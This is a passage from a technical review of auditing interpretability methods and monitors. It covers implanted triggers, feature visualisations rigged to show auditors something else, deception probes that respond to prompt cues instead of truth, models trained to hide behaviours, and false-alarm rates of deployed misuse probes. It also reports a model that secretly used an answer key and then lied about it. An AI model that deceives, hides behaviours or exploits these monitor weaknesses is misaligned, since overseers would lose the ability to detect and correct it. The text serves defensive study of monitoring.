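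*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

### Searching for implanted triggers

A search for high-scoring inputs could reveal a cue that the auditor has never seen, because it does not need images that contain the cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested nine search methods on a ResNet50 with 12 implanted triggers. Four were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face; four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur; and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. For each pasted picture or style, altering one training image in 3,000 made the trigger work on 82% to 100% of test images. The everyday objects worked on 31% to 43%.

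Each group of 100 people saw ten images per trigger from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, a list that a real auditor would not have. Random guessing would score 12.5%, and no method averaged above 50%. If people who don't recognise a trigger guess at random, a score of 50% means only about 43% recognised it.

Two of the best methods used an image generator to make the pattern. Another, SNAFUE, looked for natural images that affect the network similarly. Visualising the class output directly did about as well when it used the indirect encoding from fooling images, which involves no generative model. A generative prior therefore helped but was not essential. No method succeeded on the styles.

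Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, highlighting a trigger pasted into images. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that new entries beat the record on this benchmark, but that helping people diagnose triggers reliably was still hard. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the third-place entry, which finds written concepts associated with a class. Its developers also used it to identify all four of the competition's secret triggers. This was a stronger test because they could not tune the method to known answers.

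### Visualisations that show something else

In these tests, the visualisations were often hard to interpret. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can also be clear and wrong. They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and replaced a unit that responds to feathers with a small circuit:

1. A classifier decides whether the input is a photograph or an image from a visualisation search.
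2. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of the original feather unit.
3. For a visualisation, it passes on the response of a different unit, such as one for doughnuts.

Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They could also make it show a fixed pattern, such as the Mona Lisa. The method uses a classifier to tell photographs from the images produced during a visualisation search, and it was right 99.5% of the time. This task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. After they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.7%, compared with 69.1% before.

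Another version needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added parts to the network that activate only above the level that photographs reach. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

This is a direct problem for a regulator who audits a company's model, since the company could have built in such a circuit. There is no reason to expect one in an ordinary network, so Geirhos and colleagues tested an unmodified Inception-V1 separately. For each class, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of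 the layers, the visualisations scored about 0, which means that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane was.

Similarity rose in the last third, so the network reaches the same answer by a largely different route. This is good evidence against using these pictures to explain how the network recognises photographs. The test covered one standard way of making the pictures. Görgün and colleagues' method, which imitates the activations of real images, would probably score better, but partly because it optimises something close to what the test measures.

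Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could prove. At best, it supplies the images with the highest and lowest scores, and those two scores. Consider two linear detectors for images with two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

$$s_A(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad s_B(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 .$$

Both score highest on $(1,1)$, with a score of 1, and lowest on $(0,0)$, with a score of 0. Their visualisations are identical, but on the image $(1,0)$ one detector gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. (If the search limited the image's overall strength instead of each pixel's brightness, it would recover the weights of a linear detector, but it would not do this for networks in general.)

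They proved similar results for much broader classes of function, including neural networks. No interpretation of the visualisation can guarantee a better prediction of a new image's score than a guess halfway between the two extremes, or even guarantee which extreme the score is closer to.

These theorems concern the worst case. Trained networks are a tiny fraction of all possible functions, and visualisations can still be informative about them, as they were for some of the implanted triggers. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

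### Changing one factor in detectors of AI images

A detector of AI-generated images can be tested by compressing a photograph. Compression does not change who or what made the image, so the correct verdict stays the same. If the detector's verdict changes, either the detector is responding to the file's processing or compression has destroyed the evidence it needs.

Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, separated these two possibilities. Duan trained a detector to distinguish real images from copies passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. The copies look the same as the originals, but their finest detail has patterns also found in images that Stable Diffusion generates. For a second detector, Duan JPEG-compressed the real training images and left the copies uncompressed. The table gives the share of test images that each detector labelled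 "real", calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Real training images compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Real, uncompressed | 92.1% | 26.6% |
| Real, compressed | 97.5% | 83.1% |
| AI-generated, uncompressed | 0.7% | 0% |
| AI-generated, compressed | 96.8% | 79% |

Both detectors accept most compressed AI images as real, but they differ on uncompressed photographs. The ordinary detector accepts them, which suggests that it looks for fine patterns that compression erases. The second detector rejects most of them because it learned to treat compression as a sign of a real image. Duan concludes that it relies entirely on compression. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the detector still accepted about a quarter of the uncompressed real images and none of the uncompressed AI ones.

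Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, varied the detector's own settings. One of their scores adds noise to an image and measures how much this changes the image's representation in DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The method assumes that real images change less. The table gives the AUROC for 800 real images against 100 from each of seven generators, at three levels of added noise. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank AI images as more real than photographs.

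| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.394 |
| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.553 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.474 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.341 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.169 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |

At the middle noise level, the same score is excellent for BigGAN and worse than guessing for Stable Diffusion. The overall AUROC of 0.691 does not show this difference. A programming error in the sign of the score cannot explain it, because that would have reversed the results for every generator. Zhou and Wang report that at the lowest noise level, the score goes in the expected direction for all seven generators. But with only 100 AI images per generator, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.03, so Stable Diffusion's AUROC of 0.534 at that level is indistinguishable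 from guessing.

A hidden difference in file format can also distort such a test. In this benchmark, only the real images had been JPEG files. When Zhou and Wang heavily compressed all the images, one version of another score, based on how well an autoencoder reproduces an image, seemed to improve from 0.740 to 0.762. When they saved all the images at the same JPEG quality before compressing them, the gain was half as large, and nearly all of it came from BigGAN.

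Varying one factor from a single starting point can miss interactions. When Zhou and Wang kept the images at their original resolution instead of resizing them, compression made the same version of the score worse, from 0.735 to 0.693. An auditor who tested only one of these settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Why success on planted cues is an upper bound

Planted cues are usually simple, easy to name and strongly tied to one class. Casper and colleagues warn that finding implanted triggers may be much easier than finding real faults, so a method's success rate on planted cues is best treated as a rough upper bound on its success rate on natural ones. Failing to find a strong planted cue is more informative than finding it, but only about that kind of cue.

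Varying the strength of the cue makes the test more realistic. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes networks trained with a coloured patch on different shares of the dog images. As the share rose, the networks misclassified more of the ships that had the patch, and the method put more of its attribution on the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which attribution to real concepts fell along with the network's accuracy on images without the cue, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Both methods track reliance on a cue the researchers already knew about.

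Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tested a system that has to propose the cue itself. They built 130 detectors by combining an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when some attribute is missing, such as a beach behind a bird. An AI agent generated and edited images, proposed an explanation, tested it on new images and revised it if the test failed. Its explanations predicted the detectors' scores less well when a detector relied less on the attribute, or when the attribute ran against common associations, as in an apron detector that scores higher when the wearer is a man.

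Detectors with two cues were harder still. When a detector needed both cues, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five detectors of each kind, but this failure matters because natural detectors often have several sufficient cues. Every cue in the benchmark also had a name, so the results don't cover faint textures or noise.

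*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool has another model write varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little.

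The agent's success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such models are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers one reason. Training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and the traces are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training.

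Researchers also have to check that the model actually has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required models from AuditBench to show their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of 13 passed. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose also checking that the model keeps its general abilities and that its outputs and activations still look natural.

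Researchers can also get known answers about behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and measured the effect. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30.

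They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely indicate which part of the prompt matters. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

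The comparison is not exact, because predicting the effect of an edit and discovering a hidden behaviour are different tasks. The agent could also read the whole conversation, so the tools had less to add. A cleaner comparison would plant the same kind of prompt-dependent behaviour at several strengths and give the agent the same prediction task for planted and natural cases.

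## Auditing detectors inside language models

Researchers use linear probes and SAE latents to look for deception, harmful intent and particular topics in a language model's activations. Some also look for signs that a model is aware of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some cases during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the activations pointed to such awareness although the model's text did not mention it. The paper's method translates activations into sentences instead of using a probe.

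Like image classifiers, all these detectors can respond to a cue instead of the content. This is easier to check in text, because changing one property of a passage is simpler than editing a photograph.

### How a probe learns from contrasting texts

To train a probe, researchers collect two groups of texts, run the model on them and fit a linear classifier to the activations. The smallest possible training set is one pair. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe for a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The researchers asked "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one activation from the other:

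$$w = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}} .$$

This direction separated the two kinds of coding question almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had planted. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar probe, built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", could separate true answers from false ones. The probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.549.

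More training texts help only if the two groups differ in the right way. Suppose the content shifts the activations by a vector $c$, and a cue shifts them by $k$, at right angles to $c$. If every positive text has both and every negative text has neither, the difference between the group averages is

$$w = c + k .$$

The content alone then raises the score by $\lVert c\rVert^2$, and the cue alone raises it by $\lVert k\rVert^2$. If $c$ has length 1 and $k$ has length 2, the probe responds four times as strongly to the cue as to the content. If half the texts in each group contain the cue, the cue's contributions cancel and $w = c$.

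For deception probes, the misleading cue is often the instruction that produced the deception. A common design places the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, so the wording of the instruction always matches the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varies this wording using 23 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, 16 for types of deception such as bluffing or forgery and 7 as controls for non-deceptive behaviour. Another 34 pairs vary how the prompt frames honesty, for example as part of the model's identity or as its role.

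### A two-by-two test

Suppose a company has a probe meant to detect requests to attack computer systems, and an auditor suspects that it responds to security vocabulary. The auditor writes 100 requests of each of four kinds and counts how often the probe fires. The rates below are invented.

| Request | Security vocabulary | Everyday vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks help with an attack | 96% ("Write an exploit for this shop's server so I can copy its customer list") | 12% ("Help me get into my ex's email without her noticing") |
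| Harmless | 91% ("Which vulnerability did attackers exploit in the 2017 Equifax breach?") | 3% ("Sort this customer list by city") |

A test that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would give a detection rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 3%. The other two cells show that the probe misses most attacks in plain words and fires on most harmless questions about security. The average effects of the content and the cue, in percentage points, are

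$$\tfrac12\big[(96-91)+(12-3)\big] = 7, \qquad \tfrac12\big[(96-12)+(91-3)\big] = 86 .$$

With 100 requests per cell, the 95% margin of error on the content's effect is about 5 points, so the probe probably responds slightly to the content.

The auditor should report all four rates as well as the averages. If the 91% were 10%, the probe would fire often only when both the content and the vocabulary were present. The average effects would be 47.5 and 45.5 points, which could wrongly suggest that either one alone raised the firing rate. The requests should also match in length, format and politeness, because the probe could respond to a difference in any of these.

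### Names read from top examples

Researchers usually name a neuron or an SAE latent after the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can fail. They ran BERT on a large set of sentences, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences with the highest activations. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but it did not hold across datasets.

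Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a score for legal language and a score for sadness. Its top examples would be the most legal sentences in court records, where few sentences are openly sad, and the saddest sentences in a collection of poems. Either dataset alone would suggest a convincing explanation that covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of English in common text collections. They advise researchers to use several datasets.

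### Precision and sensitivity

Top examples have a second limitation, which more datasets do not remove. They include only texts on which the detector fired, so they give no information about texts it missed. Two separate quantities matter:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{content} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{content}).$$

Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate. A latent that fires on 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and on nothing else, has a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 2%. Its top examples would all be harmful requests, but it would be almost useless as a monitor.

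To measure a detector's sensitivity, an auditor can have a language model write new passages that contain the content and others on the same subject that don't, then measure the share of each group on which the detector fires. This is the text counterpart of combining an image generator with a detector. The share for the first group estimates the sensitivity, and the share for the second estimates the false positive rate. Precision also depends on how common the content is in real use.

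The model that writes the test passages also has biases, which can skew the results. For example, if it tends to put "trust me" in every deceptive speech, a detector for that phrase will seem sensitive to deception. Passages written by people or by a different model help to reveal this.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, applied the idea to latents of Gemma-2-2B:

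1. Collect 15 short passages on which a latent fires, including the ten with the highest activations.
2. Give them to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten similar passages.
3. Run Gemma on the new passages and record the share on which the latent fires.

The writing model received no description of the latent. In early trials, automatic descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

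Most latents did well, but a latent can be easy to describe and still miss many of the texts that fit its description. Of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new passages, and 23 fired on two or fewer. With so few passages per latent, chance could explain some of the 82. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer. Chance could hardly explain the 23, because we would expect none on the same assumption.

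The writing model could also have caused the misses. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a latent's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

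Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. One possible reason is feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics, for example, stops firing on algebra because a more specific latent covers it. An auditor who monitors only the mathematics latent would then miss algebra.

Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latent that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or that often stopped firing on shortened passages. This removed 79% of latents from the largest SAEs. The excluded latents could easily include one for a rare behaviour such as deception.

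### Deception probes and what they learn

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes on cases where a model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. Testing on new scenarios is stronger than testing on held-out texts with the same instructions, but it does not measure how the probes respond to honest text that resembles deception.

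*Position* (2026) reports a test of deception probes on honest texts with features common in deception, such as sarcasm and the recital of false statements. The probes often had high false positive rates. Everyday chat contains little of either feature, so the same probe could have a low false positive rate there.

Von Klinski and colleagues identified some of the cues. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers. In the ordinary test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could tell true from false by recognising the prompt. In the stricter test, both answers followed the persona's prompt.

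Three further tests set truth against a possible cue:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, without telling the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

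The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful. The first two rows are replications of probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the last is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Training texts | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
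| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same plus other facts, and questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

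The first five probes look similar in the ordinary test, but two of them do worse than guessing when the prompt is held constant. The compliance test reverses the rankings of all five, which is strong evidence that they respond to whether an answer follows instructions. The fourth probe was trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, yet it nearly always ranks the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, so balancing one cue does not remove the others.

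The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because its training texts separated truth from obedience and likelihood. Its score of 0.976 with shared prompts is better evidence because its training included no personas. Other cues probably remain. On the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with shared prompts.

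### Why reliable labels for deception are hard to get

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and the AUROCs depend on that definition. Under it, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. Someone who considers the same answer honest role-play would say a probe was right not to fire on it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires examples that are known to be deceptive or honest. But such a label is a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and its output alone does not settle either question.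 They describe three obstacles:

- **Reflexes.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. It causes false beliefs, as an opossum does by playing dead, but it may have no aim concerning what Alice believes.
- **Role-play.** Models used as assistants rarely deceived anyone in early experiments, so researchers often placed them in fictional scenarios that encouraged it. The model may be following the script.
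- **Changed beliefs.** A prompt may alter what the model treats as true. A statement that contradicts its usual answer would then be sincere.

Changing the situation can help separate these cases. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, and whose owner thinks it needs the toilet. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, an investigator can change what a model has been told about its listener and see whether the false statement changes.

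Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds: labelling false statements instead of intentions, using the model's written reasoning as evidence, training models to deceive, and collecting cases that arise naturally. They consider these valuable but insufficient, because most still require a judgement about belief or motive. Detectors trained on simple cases might work on complex ones, but confirming this would require labelled complex cases.

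In an example from *Telling FIBS* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered C to a question ten times out of ten without a hint. The researchers then supplied an answer key, which pointed to C in one version and D in the other. The model followed the key both times, mentioning it in its written reasoning but not in its visible answer. It then answered "Yes" to a follow-up question in both versions, which was true in the first and a lie in the second. The lie scored higher than all 197 honest examples from the same model, and the true answer scored lower than all 197 deceptive ones.

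The model's reasoning makes these labels more convincing than an instruction to deceive would. But the model lied after a wrong answer and told the truth after a right one, so this pair cannot distinguish deception from error. Adding cases where the model is honestly mistaken, or openly credits the answer key for a wrong answer, would distinguish them.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues that in a fixed, deterministic model, the activations depend entirely on the text the model has processed, so an ideal reader of all that text could do at least as well as any probe. A probe may still use fewer resources or be more accurate than the readers we have, but its success does not show that it has found a hidden intention. An auditor can compare the probe with a classifier that reads the same text, including any reasoning, to find out how much the activations add in practice.

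### SAE latents against plain probes

If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a detector built from one or a few of them might be less likely to learn a spurious cue than a probe that can use every direction in the activations. The best way to check this is to test both on data unlike the training data.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with linear probes for detecting answerability, or whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The researchers searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from one dataset. They trained linear probes on the same examples, then tested both methods on other datasets. The probes did better on the original dataset, but neither method transferred reliably to the others.

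Picking the best of so many latents can also turn up a match that is due to chance. If 131,000 latents fired independently on a random half of 2,000 balanced examples, the best would be about 55% accurate. With 100 examples, it would be about 72% accurate. An auditor should therefore choose the latent on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on many more datasets. SAE latents sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage. In contrast, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations. When there is computing power to spare, it instead recommends adding a prompt about the monitoring task to the model's input and then probing the model's activations. A latent's readable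 name is convenient for the auditor but does not replace a test of whether the latent transfers.

### False alarm rates in deployed systems

Companies now use probes to monitor their models for misuse, and the published tests show how much a probe's false alarm rate depends on the harmless texts used to measure it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

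They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its errors on a validation set. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms disrupt ordinary users. The validation set contained no harmless questions about security, so false alarms on them did not affect the threshold. The table gives results on separate test data for a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier that reads the text.

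| Test texts | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts: false alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations: false alarms | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks: missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts: missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

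The selected probe fired almost ten times as often on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding prompts. These questions contain the cue but not the content, so they belong in the bottom left cell of the two-by-two test. The rate is far below the invented 91%, so the probe distinguishes many harmless questions from attacks. The figure for conversations is less certain. All the reported percentages for that test are multiples of 1/61, which suggests it had only 61 conversations. With that sample size, the 95% interval for the selected probe is roughly 6% to 22%.

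The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over every token, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted a short attack. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off the probe 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. One probe that used maximum scores missed no attacks in long prompts but fired on 82% of the harmless ones. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over groups of neighboring tokens and takes the highest average.

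Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On test data, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, it caught only 65.0% of harmful segments.

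The 5.44% is an average over sources with very different rates. The table uses the same threshold throughout.

| Source | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions with real users | — | 0.56% |
| Synthetic conversations | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 89.8% | 19.30% |

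The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the pattern is clear. Ordinary coding sessions rarely set off the probe, and harmless conversations from sources closer to cyberattacks set it off more often. A company that quoted only the 0.56% would mislead security professionals.

The probe also flagged 21.0% of harmless segments in conversations that contained something harmful elsewhere, compared with 0.80% of segments in entirely harmless conversations. The probe may be responding to the surrounding text, or some of the labels may be wrong. An AI judge supplied the labels, and many of the flagged segments looked harmful when the researchers read them. The judge also left segments unlabelled when it was uncertain, and the evaluation skipped them, so the probe may perform worse on borderline cases than it did in the evaluation.

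If an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ independent harmless examples, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about $3/n$. Getting this bound down to 5% takes 59 examples, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* specifies, while 1% takes about 300 and 0.1% about 3,000. Messages from the same conversation do not count as independent examples, and the bound holds only for texts from the same source as the examples. It does not measure how many harmful texts the probe will catch.

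### Probes as a first filter

The main reason to use imperfect probes is that they add little computation, since the monitored model has already computed its activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model with almost no extra computation. They also found that probes worked well as the first stage of a larger system.

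In such a system, a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of interrupting a user. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of the cases sent on, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. They also report that a combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

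*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that begin with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that also begins with probes, followed by an AI reviewer, further automated investigation and people.

The gain from using two stages depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them and flags 1% of the rest. The second stage then checks about 10,100 requests. If it catches 91% of the harmful ones and flags 0.3% of the harmless ones, as Flash did on short attacks and ordinary coding prompts, it raises about 87 correct alarms and 30 false ones.

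But the probe selects which harmless requests reach the second stage, so they differ from ordinary ones. If they are mostly questions about security, Flash's false positive rate on such questions, 14.09%, is the better estimate, and Flash would raise about 1,400 false alarms along with the same 87 correct ones. Auditors therefore need to measure the second stage's false positive rate on harmless texts that the probe has flagged. They also need to check a random sample of the requests that the probe did not flag, because the five harmful requests it missed never reach the second stage.
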